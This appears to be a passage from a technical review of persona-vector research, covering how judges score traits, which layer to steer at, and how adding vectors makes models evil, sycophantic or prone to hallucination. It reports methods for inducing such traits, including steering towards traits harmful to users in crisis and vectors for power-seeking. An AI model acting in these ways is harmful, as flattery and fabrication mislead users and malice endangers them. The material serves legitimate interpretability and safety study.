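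Geng and colleagues average the integers from 0 to 100, weighting each by the probability that the judge assigns to it, instead of using the single number the judge outputs. If the judge puts 60% on 80 and 40% on 70, the score is 76. Ma and colleagues do something similar. Averaging reduces one source of random error, so scores are more stable, but it can't correct a judge that assigns high probability to a wrong score.

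Two other checks against human opinion look better, partly because of their design. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report 91% agreement, but their annotators compared pairs in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. This leaves out the hard cases, which are near the filter's cutoff of 50. Feng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.91 between the judge and three human experts on 200 responses. The models that produced these were steered to very different degrees, so the responses for each trait probably ranged from no sign of it to an extreme form. Over such a wide range, two raters' scores can correlate strongly even if they disagree about many individual responses.

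Replacing the judge hardly changes the vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated their extraction with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, and for all four of their traits the new vector had a cosine of at least 0.93 with the original. For evil, the cosine was 0.99 with character descriptions and 0.93 with dialogues, the format in which only 14% of pairs had passed the filter. The lower cosine for dialogues makes sense because, with fewer responses left, each of the judge's decisions has more influence on the average. High cosines are to be expected, since two judges that disagree about a few responses still leave mostly the same ones to average. The results are good evidence that the choice of judge matters little for extraction, but they can't reveal errors that both judges make.

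The judge also scores the steered text when researchers test the vector, and the evidence on this use is mixed. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same steered responses for ten traits at four steering strengths. The three judges' average scores never differed by more than 3.4 points on the 100-point scale.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues' two judges differed far more. The researchers extracted an evil vector from dialogues and tested it on new dialogues. Steering raised the average evil score by about 19 points with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and by about 46 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did both the filtering and the scoring. Averaged over all test formats, the switch to DeepSeek-V4-Flash moved the dialogue vector from the least effective of four to the most effective. The researchers describe the two sets of results as qualitatively the same, which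 is true in that every vector increased evil under both judges. Some of the gap could come from new samples and the slightly different vector, but the choice of judge seems to affect the reported steering effect much more than it affects the vector.

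## Which layer should the vector come from?

The subtraction gives a separate vector for every layer, and some of these vectors steer the model much better than others. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) rule out the first and last few layers from the start, because early layers mainly process syntax and individual tokens, and late layers mainly prepare the next token. This leaves many middle layers to choose from.

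### Searching by steering

Researchers usually choose the layer by trial and error. They take the vector from one layer, add it to the residual stream at that layer while the model answers questions, and have the judge score the answers for the trait. They repeat this at other layers with the same steering coefficient and keep the layer with the highest average score. A high trait score is of little use if the answers no longer make sense, so careful researchers also set a minimum coherence score.

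Izawa and colleagues report that Anthropic's team tried every fourth layer in the original search. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the team chose layer 16 for hallucination and layer 20 for every other trait. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, they chose layer 16 for every trait. Trying every fourth layer takes seven steering runs in Qwen instead of 28, but it could miss the best layer.

Feng and colleagues published a comparison for their ten personality vectors in Qwen2.5-7B. They steered at five layers with a coefficient of 1 and scored only the trait, not coherence. The table gives their averages and four of the traits, along with scores for the unsteered model from another of their experiments:

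| Layer | Mean of ten traits | Careless | Nervous | Self-interested | Dependable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 49.4 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 93.5 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 3.6 | 14.1 | 7.6 | 93.9 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 9.0 | 17.2 | 8.0 | 94.1 |
| 15 | 56.9 | 15.6 | 19.5 | 8.7 | 93.8 |
| 20 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 45.5 | 10.7 | 93.7 |
| 25 | 56.7 | 17.5 | 21.2 | 8.2 | 94.0 |

Steering at layer 5 does almost nothing. Layer 20 raises the average by 22 points, about three times as much as layer 15 or layer 25. Excluding the carelessness trait shrinks the gap between layers 15 and 20 from 14.5 points to 8.4, which is still large.

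Layer 20 is the best layer for eight of the ten traits. The exceptions are "dependable" and "calm", on which the unsteered model already scores 93.5 and 96.1. Steering can hardly raise these scores, and the five layers differ by less than half a point. That difference is within the noise, because Feng and colleagues report scores for layer 20 with a coefficient of 1 in two places, and the two sets differ by up to 1.9 points. The choice of layer also matters little for "self-interested", because the score stays low whichever layer they steer.

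A coefficient of 1 is reasonable for comparing layers. If the negative responses have average activation n and the positive ones p, the vector is p − n, and adding it once to n gives p at every layer, whatever the vector's length. But the ranking might change with another coefficient. At layer 20, doubling the coefficient raised the score for "nervous" from 45.6 to 96.8, and a larger coefficient might have raised the score as much at layer 15. If layer 15 could reach the same trait score with equally coherent text, the choice of layer would matter less than it appears to in the table.

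Feng and colleagues also compared the layers on the same held-out evaluation questions they then used to test the vectors. Picking the best of five layers on the test questions makes the test results look slightly too good. The bias is probably small here because layer 20 led by so much, but it would matter more in a search over 28 layers with similar scores. Comparing the layers on a third set of questions would avoid the problem.

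### What a sweep costs

Zeng and colleagues tested five layers with six coefficients each, from 0 to 2.5, so their comparison of layers doesn't depend on a single coefficient. The 30 combinations took 9.6 hours per trait for Qwen3-8B on one H100, a data-centre GPU. For gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model, they took 3.0 hours on an H100 with answer length capped, and 12.6 hours on an H200, which has more memory. At 9.6 hours each, their 53 traits would take about three weeks on one GPU.

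This sweep doesn't cover all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, though they call it exhaustive. Trying every layer with six coefficients would take about 69 hours per trait, at the same rate of about 19 minutes per combination. Some of that time would be redundant, as it is in the existing sweep, where the five runs with a coefficient of 0 repeat the same experiment because none of them adds the vector.

The best layer differed between the two models. In Qwen3-8B it was most often layer 20, followed by layer 25, while in gpt-oss-20b it was most often layer 15. Converting to relative depth doesn't produce a common rule either:

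| Model | Layers in the model | Usual best layer | Relative depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 20 | 56% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 15 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 71% |

Within one model, the best layers for different traits are closer together. Zeng and colleagues report that they clustered tightly enough for one layer to be nearly optimal for almost all traits, and they used layer 20 of Qwen3-8B for all their experiments on pairs of traits. This suggests saving work by sweeping the layers for only a few traits in each new model and reusing the chosen layer for the rest. That won't always find the best layer, as hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B shows.

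The sweep can also be skipped for traits that are already near the ceiling. Zeng and colleagues propose scoring the unsteered model on 20 to 40 questions and skipping the sweep if the average is 70 or more. Together with a rule for traits that the model refuses to show, this would skip 40% of the sweeps in Qwen3-8B and 56% in gpt-oss-20b. Judged against the full sweeps, it would wrongly skip only one trait, optimism in gpt-oss-20b, which steering raised by 10.3 points, just above the 10-point cutoff for calling a trait steerable.

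Zeng and colleagues apply that cutoff to the gain at their largest coefficient, averaged over all the layers they tried, so a trait that responds mainly at one layer can miss it even if the response there is strong. In Feng and colleagues' data, steering towards "solitary" gains 15.1 points at layer 20 but only 6.2 on average over the five layers, which would miss the cutoff. However, Feng and colleagues also used a smaller coefficient than Zeng and colleagues' 2.5.

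### Why one layer stands out

Izawa and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so they could use cosine similarity to compare vectors from different depths for six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist persona they call "loser". They also computed separate vectors from the inputs and outputs of each attention and MLP sublayer to see which ones changed the vector's direction.

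The direction drifts gradually through the early layers. It then turns sharply when one attention component adds its output, in layer 20 of Qwen and layer 14 of Llama, and stays nearly constant up to the last layer. To test whether this turn happens to all text at that depth, the same comparison was run on average activations from answers to 1,000 ordinary questions. Llama showed no sharp change at that point, while Qwen showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The evidence that the turn is specific to personas is therefore clearer for Llama.

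An attention part plausibly causes the turn. The positive and negative responses differ because of their system prompts, and attention is the only part of a layer that can move information from the prompt to the response tokens. But the attention part seems to do more than pass on the instruction. When Izawa and colleagues added the vector to its output with a coefficient of 2.5, the model showed the trait substantially more, even though the system prompt contained an instruction to behave neutrally. Adding vectors to MLP outputs had little effect at any depth.

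An attention part consists of several heads, which work in parallel, and its output is the sum of what they write. The persona vector at that output is therefore also a sum, with one contribution from each head:

v = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H

Izawa and colleagues score head i by the dot product cᵢ · v, which is the projection of cᵢ onto v without the division by v's length. The scores add up to v · v, the squared length of the vector, so each score is the head's share of the total. If three heads contribute (3, 1), (1, 1) and (0, −1), the vector is (4, 1) and the scores are 13, 5 and −1, which add up to 17. The negative score means that the third head pushes slightly against the trait.

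In both models, three heads scored far above the rest. Izawa and colleagues found the same ranking with cosine similarity, so these heads don't score highly just because their output vectors are large. They write that the same three heads score highest for every trait, but in their steering settings they used three different heads, all in layer 19, for hallucination in Qwen.

They then disabled heads while using a system prompt to elicit the trait, beginning with the top heads in layer 20 of Qwen and going on to those in layers 15 and 19. The trait scores fell sharply. Disabling random heads, or the top heads of two layers where steering had little effect, caused no such drop. This is good evidence that the model uses these heads to produce the trait. It also suggests that layer 20 is not the only layer involved, since layers 15 and 19 were chosen because steering there had raised the trait.

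If a few heads write most of the trait, steering only those heads should disturb the rest of the residual stream less. Izawa and colleagues tested this by comparing the highest average trait score that steering at each location could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. Across six traits, two directions and two models, steering the three heads was best in 20 of 24 cases. For raising humour in Qwen, it scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream at the end of the layer, as the original pipeline does.

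The result is less convincing for the traits that Anthropic cared most about. The residual stream just after attention worked best for raising evil, sycophancy or hallucination in Llama. It scored 56.3 for hallucination, compared with 38.5 for the three heads and 26.4 for the residual stream at the end of the layer. These comparisons also appear to use layer 14 throughout. The original search had chosen layer 16 for the residual stream, so the standard method may have been at a disadvantage.

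The turn fits most of the original layer choices, since layer 20 in Qwen and layer 16 in Llama are the first multiples of four at or after it. Hallucination in Qwen is an exception, because the original search chose layer 16 and Izawa and colleagues found the strongest effect at layer 19. The turn also can't explain why steering gets worse again in later layers. Izawa and colleagues report that Qwen's vector at layer 25 points almost the same way as the one at layer 20, yet Feng and colleagues got only a third of the gain at layer 25, probably because few layers remain after it to act on the change.

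The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. In Gemma-3-12B, the direction turns several times, at points that depend on the trait, and steering the attention output works well at six or more layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B has no sharp turn, and steering works best at layer 27, 32 or 39, depending on the trait. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the same function over more layers. But these two models also differ from the smaller ones in design, so either difference could be responsible. Looking for a turn in a new model takes little compute because it needs only the vectors, but the model may have several turns or no sharp one.

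### Choosing without a full sweep

The simplest alternative is to use a fixed layer. Wu and Henriksson steered all seven of their traits at a layer about halfway up each model, which was layer 20 in Qwen3-4B, layer 32 in Qwen3-32B and layer 12 in gpt-oss-20b. They cited earlier research for this choice rather than a search of their own.

How well the halfway layer works depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it is layer 16, the layer the original search chose. In Qwen2.5-7B, it is layer 14, and steering at the nearest layer Feng and colleagues tried had about a third of its best effect. In gpt-oss-20b, it is three layers below the one Zeng and colleagues most often found best.

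A fixed layer also makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. Wu and Henriksson found that steering towards a trait changed the quality of short answers by an average of 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Qwen3-4B, but by only 0.021 in Qwen3-32B. They relate the difference to model capacity. The larger model may be harder to steer, or layer 32 may just be a poor place to steer it.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate method in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. They combined a fixed layer for each trait with one chosen for each prompt. They extracted their vectors from text already labelled as high or low in one of five personality traits, not from generated instructions, but their method of choosing layers could work with any vector.

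To find the fixed layer, they gave the model neutral prompts, added a very small amount of the vector at each layer, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They kept the layer with the largest change. This takes much less work than a normal sweep because the model doesn't have to write whole answers and nobody has to judge them. However, it measures only the size of the change, not whether the change is towards the trait, so a layer where adding a little of the vector makes the model ramble would also score highly.

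For each new prompt, they also looked for the layer where steering changed the model's output scores the most. They then steered at both layers, with a weight of 0.8 on the fixed one and 0.2 on the other. They measured success as the gap between trait scores when steering up and when steering down, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | Both layers | Fixed layer only | Prompt's layer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
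| Llama-3-8B | 2.64 | 1.47 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.80 | 2.06 | 1.60 |

(For the last entry the paper prints an average of 1.8, but the five trait scores behind it average 1.6.)

In Llama, steering at a second layer with a weight of only 0.2 nearly doubles the effect. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to choosing the layer at runtime, which they say applies the steering where the current prompt is most sensitive. However, the combined method also steers at two layers instead of one. A comparison with two fixed layers would show whether choosing a layer for each prompt matters.

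*SYNC* deals with several personas at once, giving each its own layer and choosing those layers again at every token. Adding all the vectors at one layer tends to make them interfere with each other. The method also follows from a finding in Llama-3.1-8B without steering, where activations matched a power-seeking vector and a vector for accepting harmful changes to the model's goals at different layers, and these layers changed as the answer went on.

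The method chooses a layer for each persona using the cosine similarity between the current activation and that persona's vector at each layer. It averages this similarity over the last 32 tokens and subtracts the usual value for that layer and persona. It then subtracts the average of the same quantity across the other personas and picks the layer where the result is highest. Because that average divides by the number of other personas, the formula is undefined for a single persona vector and would need changing for the standard pipeline.

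*SYNC* scored higher than two fixed-layer methods in 21 of 28 comparisons, and significantly higher than both in 15. But it also adds the average of all the persona vectors at every layer while the model reads the prompt, which the other methods don't do. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers kept this step but used fixed layers after the prompt. Choosing layers at every token significantly improved the steering of individual personas further in only one of four combinations of model and extraction method.

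For vectors from the difference of means, the results also vary by trait. In both models, *SYNC* had the strongest effect on evil and hallucination, but fixed separate layers did better for sycophancy. On a five-point scale, Mistral-7B's sycophancy score rose by 0.299 per unit of steering with fixed layers and fell slightly with *SYNC*. So far, there is little reason to replace a fixed layer with a moving one when steering a single trait.

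### Is the best layer for steering also the best for measuring?

Measuring a trait requires a layer where activations differ clearly between responses with and without the trait, whether or not later layers use that difference. Steering, however, depends heavily on later layers using it.

Hoppe and colleagues use a measuring criterion to choose the layer for steering. They project the activations of texts high and low in a trait onto its vector and compute the Fisher ratio at each layer:

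F = (μ₊ − μ₋)² / (σ₊² + σ₋²)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections for the two groups, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. Suppose that at one layer the averages are 6 and 2, and both variances are 1. The ratio is 16/2 = 8. At another layer the averages are 10 and 2, but both variances are 16, so the ratio is 64/32 = 2. The averages are further apart at the second layer, but the groups overlap more, so a single projection is less informative about which group it belongs to.

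This criterion requires no steering, so it takes much less compute than a sweep. Hoppe and colleagues report that their method works less well without it, so separation seems to be at least a useful guide to where steering works. But their vectors are the weights of trained classifiers, and the result may not hold for vectors computed as a difference of means.

Other evidence suggests that the best layer for measuring a trait can differ from the best layer for steering. If the direction in Qwen2.5-7B barely changes after layer 20, layer 25 could be about as good for measuring, provided the responses are still well separated there, but it is clearly worse for steering. *SYNC* chose its fixed layers by how accurately each one separated responses with a persona from those without it. In Llama-3.1-8B, it chose layer 11 for evil, 12 for sycophancy and 14 for hallucination, whereas Anthropic's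 steering search had chosen layer 16 for all three. The comparison is only partial, because *SYNC* steered at each layer while testing it. It also didn't allow two personas to share a layer, which could account for some of the difference.

The same criterion can also select implausible layers. For a wealth-seeking persona, it chose layer 0, the first, in both Llama and Mistral. A layer that early is unlikely to represent a general disposition, and the two sets of responses may just have differed in vocabulary.

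A direct test would rank the layers by how well projections of unsteered responses predict the judge's trait score, then compare this ranking with the one from a steering sweep. The responses need to be unsteered because adding αv to an activation raises its projection onto v by α times the length of v, whatever the model goes on to write. In the earlier example with v = (3, 4), steering with a coefficient of 2 raised the projection from 2 to 12.

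## Does adding the vector produce evil, sycophancy and hallucination?

Steering is also the main test of a finished vector. Researchers compare the judge's trait scores on the held-out questions with and without the vector added. The prompt must not ask for the trait, because a model told to be evil could give evil answers just by following the instruction.

According to Anthropic's announcement, the model began to talk about unethical acts when the evil vector was added. With the sycophancy vector it flattered the user, and with the hallucination vector it made up information. Anthropic concluded that the vectors causally affect the character the model expresses. The announcement gives sample responses but no trait scores, so it doesn't show how often the effect occurs or how strong it is.

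Other groups have since measured the effect using slightly different versions of the test. Zeng and colleagues used no system prompt. Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave their base models unfinished sentences about Alex without the description of his character. Izawa and colleagues made the test harder by keeping the negative system prompts used in the extraction. For evil, these were instructions to be ethical and to avoid suggestions that could cause harm, so the vector had to counteract an explicit instruction. Trait scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the trait has the same name.

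### What a successful test establishes

The steered and unsteered runs differ only in the vector, so adding it must cause any consistent difference in their trait scores. The model may still represent the trait in other ways, and the vector may capture only part of it.

For example, suppose the residual stream consisted of three numbers and the third had no effect on the later layers. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 5) would then steer the model equally well, although their cosine similarity is only 0.71. We could not use steering tests to determine which of them the model "really" uses. Zeng and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results, citing a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable.

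Some experimental evidence also suggests that several directions work for sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models with vectors for general roles, which were not extracted to target sycophancy. They performed about as well as vectors made specifically for sycophancy with contrastive activation addition. The test used forced-choice questions and didn't include a persona vector for sycophancy, so it doesn't show how the role vectors would compare with a persona vector. The paper also cites earlier work arguing that sycophancy consists of several components, each with its own direction and effect on behaviour. If so, a single sycophancy vector is a mixture of these directions.

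### How far the traits move

Izawa and colleagues ran the most detailed test of evil, sycophancy and hallucination, in the same two models as Anthropic. They used Anthropic's published prompts for each trait and averaged every result over five runs. Each run paired 20 held-out questions with five negative system prompts, giving 100 responses per setting. When steering the whole residual stream, they tried 11 coefficients from 0.5 to 10.

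Izawa and colleagues combine trait and coherence scores into a single number. For each minimum coherence score, they find the highest trait score that any coefficient achieves while keeping coherence at or above that minimum. They then average these trait scores over all minimums from 80 up to a maximum that every steering location can reach.

Suppose this maximum is 90. One coefficient gives a trait score of 30 at a coherence of 82, and a smaller one gives 10 at a coherence of 90. The best trait score is 30 for coherence minimums between 80 and 82, and 10 for those between 82 and 90, so the combined figure is (2 × 30 + 8 × 10)/10 = 14. The combined figure can therefore be low even when a coefficient gives a moderately high trait score at a coherence just above 80.

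The table gives the combined figures for raising each trait. The first row is the standard method, which adds the vector at the end of a layer:

| Where the vector is added | Qwen: evil | Qwen: sycophancy | Qwen: hallucination | Llama: evil | Llama: sycophancy | Llama: hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream, end of layer | 14.3 | 22.7 | 48.2 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 26.4 |
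| Residual stream, after attention | 22.3 | 40.1 | 62.7 | 41.4 | 31.5 | 56.3 |
| Attention output | 25.8 | 33.3 | 61.7 | 23.0 | 22.8 | 36.3 |
| Three selected heads | 18.2 | 49.3 | 69.0 | 29.4 | 31.4 | 38.5 |

With the standard method, coherent text shows only modest amounts of evil and sycophancy. The evil scores may be modest partly because the trait's definition is extreme. It includes malice, hatred and satisfaction from human pain, so an answer that merely recommends keeping a stranger's money would probably not score close to 100. The negative system prompts should also lower all the scores.

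These figures are total scores, so they include whatever the model would have scored without steering. This probably matters most for hallucination, since an unsteered model may also make things up.

Small differences between the figures mean little. Izawa and colleagues also give a second version, based on what they call the lower envelope of the same trade-off curves, in which the standard method scores 2.0 for evil in Qwen, 9.6 for sycophancy and 26.0 for hallucination. The large drop for evil suggests that the result depends heavily on how one reads the curve between the few coefficients they tested.

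Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found a real but uneven effect for evil. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training. In the final base model, the average evil score was 1.5 without steering, and the vector from character descriptions raised it by 11.2 points on the same kind of prompt. The standard deviation of the change was 26.5 points. Because the average was so close to the bottom of the scale, this means many continuations barely changed while some became very evil.

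Average coherence in this test was 58.7, well below the minimum of 80 in the table above. Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider this relatively high and say that steering largely preserves quality. But they don't give the coherence of the unsteered text alongside it, and base models often ramble even without steering, so it is unclear how much of the incoherence comes from steering.

Zeng and colleagues report larger effects. Adding the vector with a coefficient of 2.5 raised the hallucination score in Qwen3-8B by 38.6 points and the sycophancy score in gpt-oss-20b by 32.7, averaged over all the layers they tried. The best layers must have produced larger gains, but they required no minimum coherence, so some of the generated text may be poor.

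### A simple change of location

Steering only the three selected heads gave the best trade-off in most of Izawa and colleagues' tests. For raising these three traits, however, it was best in only two of six comparisons, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen. For evil in Qwen, adding the vector to the whole attention output scored 25.8, compared with 18.2 for steering the selected heads.

The second row of the table suggests a simpler improvement, which is to add the vector just after attention instead of at the end of the layer, as the standard method does. This raises the figure in all six columns, by an average of 16 points. Steering the heads also raises it in all six, but by an average of 13 points. Only the layer's MLP lies between the two residual-stream locations, and it can act on the vector when the vector is added before it.

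Only the Qwen columns for evil and sycophancy compare the locations at the layer Anthropic's search chose. In those columns, the improvement from the earlier location is still 8 points for evil and 17 for sycophancy.

When Izawa and colleagues reversed the test, the heads did much better. They used system prompts that asked for the trait and subtracted the vector to suppress it. The paper treats higher figures as better here too, so they are presumably 100 minus the remaining trait score:

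| Where the vector is subtracted | Qwen: evil | Qwen: sycophancy | Qwen: hallucination | Llama: evil | Llama: sycophancy | Llama: hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream, end of layer | 99.4 | 76.3 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 33.6 | 18.7 |
| Three selected heads | 100.0 | 91.4 | 73.1 | 99.9 | 91.5 | 91.2 |

The near-perfect figures for evil in Qwen are less impressive if the model already often refused to be evil. The Llama results are more informative. If the scale is as described, the average trait score for hallucination is more than 80 after applying the standard method and about 9 after steering the heads.

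Izawa and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, because a vector computed from the whole residual stream may include features unrelated to the trait, which a large coefficient also amplifies. This explanation fits the suppression results, but it fits less well with the results for raising the three traits, where steering the residual stream after attention worked slightly better on average than steering the heads. Steering the heads towards these traits also sometimes lowered scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following more than steering the residual stream did. Izawa and colleagues take this as a sign that harmful responses involve more than style and depend partly on the mechanisms for reasoning about facts.

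### The cost in coherence

The judge's coherence scale runs from 0 for text that isn't valid English, through 50 for a somewhat confused and rambling answer, to 100 for an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question. Two of Izawa and colleagues' examples show how differently coherence can fall. In both, the system prompt already asks Qwen for the trait, and they add more of it by steering. One answer is a humorous guide to recycling. In the other, a defeatist assistant advises someone who has missed a deadline:

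| Coefficient | Humour | Coherence | Defeatism | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

Steering the defeatist answer with a coefficient of 1 raises defeatism by 35 points and lowers coherence by 19. The recycling guide was already funny, so steering adds almost no humour. At a coefficient of 2.5, the text is mostly the word "like" repeated, but the judge still gives it 55.9 for humour. A trait score alone can therefore make steering look moderately successful when the output is useless.

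The humour column also shows that increasing the steering can eventually weaken the trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found the same pattern on average across its 50 behaviours. As the coefficient increased from 1 to 20, trait scores rose, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. Feng and colleagues report that trait scores rise steadily with the coefficient, but they may have stopped before the peak.

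For all six traits and both models, Izawa and colleagues found that coherence falls sooner and more steeply when steering amplifies a trait than when it suppresses one. Their explanation is that suppression moves the model towards neutral text, which it often writes, while amplification moves it towards text it rarely writes. Suppression also damages coherence once the coefficient is much larger than necessary.

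Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, explain the damage in a similar way and propose a remedy. They applied the extraction method to eight traits that could harm users in a mental health crisis. In three models, steering towards a single trait with a coefficient of 2 made the responses incoherent, and they wanted to add all eight vectors at once. They therefore split each vector into two parts:

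v = v_in + v_out

v_in is the part of the vector that lies along the main directions in which the model's activations vary across 500 prompts, and v_out is the remainder. Steering with v_in alone should keep the activations closer to their normal range. The resulting models were harmful and stayed reasonably coherent, but their final settings used coefficients of only 1 or 1.5, so some of the improvement may come from the weaker steering.

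### Why a knowledge test can miss the damage

Researchers often use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, to check whether steering has damaged a model. Izawa and colleagues found that steering changed MMLU scores by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at coefficients where the written answers had become incoherent. A likely reason is that MMLU requires only a short answer. In a long response, each word depends on the words before it, so errors can build up.

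Hallucination may be an exception because its vector makes wrong answers more likely, which lowers MMLU scores. In Qwen, it was also steered at an earlier layer than the other traits.

Two other common measures were not much better. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the unsteered model predicts the text, had no clear relationship with coherence. This is plausible because a word repeated many times is incoherent but easy to predict. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell somewhat, but only after coherence had collapsed.

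This seems to conflict with Anthropic's announcement, which describes an experiment on models that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on data that made them more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. The researchers then subtracted the persona vector while the model generated text. This reduced the trait but also lowered MMLU scores, which Anthropic describes as making the model less intelligent.

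Izawa and colleagues steered the original models, whereas Anthropic was trying to undo a change in the weights, which may require stronger steering. That difference could explain the results. Steering can still lower MMLU scores. When Izawa and colleagues compared steering locations with coefficients of up to 10 or more, suppressing a trait through the heads preserved MMLU scores better than the alternatives, so the scores must have fallen at some of the other locations. A drop in MMLU is therefore good evidence of damage, but a stable score is weak evidence that the text is fine.

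In the announcement, Anthropic also reported that adding the vector *during* fine-tuning, so that training shifts the model less towards the trait, caused little or no loss on MMLU. The MMLU result alone does not rule out worse writing, but the finished model runs without the vector, so there is less reason to expect the kind of collapse that steering causes.

### Would any vector do the same?

Pushing the residual stream far enough in any direction will change what a model writes, and a judge might mistake some of the damage for the trait. Testing a vector therefore requires comparing it with control vectors that disturb the model equally but are unrelated to the trait.

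Moskvoretskii and colleagues used two kinds of control, random directions and shuffled-label vectors. They applied both at the same layer and strength as the real vector, for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Each test covered five snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, with three random versions of each control.

Matching the strength is important because a longer vector has a larger effect at the same coefficient. *Persona Dosing* (2026) similarly rescales directions from two other methods to the length of the difference of means before comparing them with it.

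Evil scores stayed near zero with both controls, so random damage does not make a model sound malicious to the judge. For sycophancy, the controls lowered the score in eight of ten comparisons, while the real vector raised it by as much as 42.5 points. The comparison with an unsteered model may therefore understate how much sycophancy the real vector adds, because part of its effect offsets the drop caused by the general disturbance.

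Most of the other evidence lacks this check. Anthropic mentions no control vectors in its announcement. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither random nor shuffled vectors. Izawa and colleagues compare several places to add the real vector but don't test a random one. They did disable random attention heads as a control, which supports their claim about which heads matter but not their trait scores under steering.

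The gap is most serious for hallucination, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't test. A random disturbance is unlikely to make a model plot against its users, but it could easily make the model get facts wrong or invent details. A rise in the hallucination score might therefore reflect general damage to the model.

Suppression provides some evidence that hallucination does not come merely from disturbing the model. Subtracting a vector disturbs the model as much as adding it, so if the disturbance alone caused hallucination, subtraction should too. In Llama, subtracting the vector at the three heads seems to have almost eliminated hallucination while the text stayed coherent. This suggests that the vector's direction matters, though testing a random vector on the same questions would give more convincing evidence.

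### Do the scores depend on the judge?

Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as their judge instead of the usual GPT-4.1-mini. To check this judge, they steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards evil, hallucination and sycophancy at several layers and coefficients, and had both judges score the same responses. Neither judge scored its own text, because Qwen wrote the responses.

For all three traits, the two judges gave similar scores without steering, and their scores changed in similar ways as the coefficient increased. This makes it less likely that the steering effect is a quirk of GPT-4.1-mini. However, Zeng and colleagues describe the curves only as qualitatively similar and report no measure of agreement. OpenAI made both judges, so they may share some biases. In the main experiments, gpt-oss-20b also judged its own responses, which the check wasn't designed to cover.

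Izawa and colleagues compared their judge with three people. Each person read ten pairs of responses per trait and chose the one that showed more of it. The judge had scored one response above 80 and the other between 10 and 30, so the differences should have been obvious. People agreed with the judge on 87% of choices for evil and 90% each for sycophancy and hallucination. When they chose the more coherent of two responses, agreement was 80% for evil, 100% for sycophancy and 90% for hallucination. With only ten pairs per trait, the differences between traits could easily be chance. The results show that large differences in score are usually real, but not whether an evil score of 22 differs meaningfully from one of 14.

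### Comparing the three traits

Hallucination appears to be the easiest of the three to raise. In Izawa and colleagues' results, it has the highest figure at all four locations in Qwen and at three of the four in Llama. It was also among the five most steerable of the 53 traits that Zeng and colleagues tested in Qwen3-8B. But its scores were among the most variable, so the vector affects some answers much more than others. One reason could be that some questions offer far more opportunity to invent something.

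Evil usually has the lowest figures in Izawa and colleagues' tests, where it also starts low and has a clean result with control vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues nonetheless call it the easiest of their four traits to steer. This is hard to reconcile with the final base model, where evil rose by 11.2 points and sycophancy rose by up to 42.5 at the same coefficient. The sycophancy figure may come from a different snapshot, however. Differences in prompts, models and trait definitions could all affect the ranking.

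The evidence is most convincing for sycophancy. Steering raises it substantially in several models, the effect passed the test with control vectors, and the coherence rubric doesn't penalise flattery. But steering also has side effects. Izawa and colleagues noticed that incoherent sycophantic responses often contained whole words in capitals and few line breaks, as if steering had also made the tone overexcited.

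The coherence rubric is a particular problem for hallucination because its instructions conflict. To score 100, an answer must contain "no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". But the judge is also supposed to ignore whether the answer is correct, and a completely wrong answer can score 100. A fluent, confident fabrication could therefore lose points or receive full marks, depending on which instruction the judge gives more weight.

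If the judge applies the first instruction, successful steering towards hallucination automatically lowers coherence, and a minimum coherence score of 80 removes some of the responses that show the trait best. The hallucination figures would then be too low, and a fall in coherence could mean either that the model was writing confused text or that it was making things up fluently.

The judge doesn't seem to lower the coherence score for every invention. For the human check on coherence, Izawa and colleagues selected responses with trait scores between 80 and 100, and half of them also had to score above 80 for coherence. They found enough responses that met both criteria for hallucination, so a response can score highly on hallucination and coherence. This doesn't rule out a smaller penalty that affects many responses.

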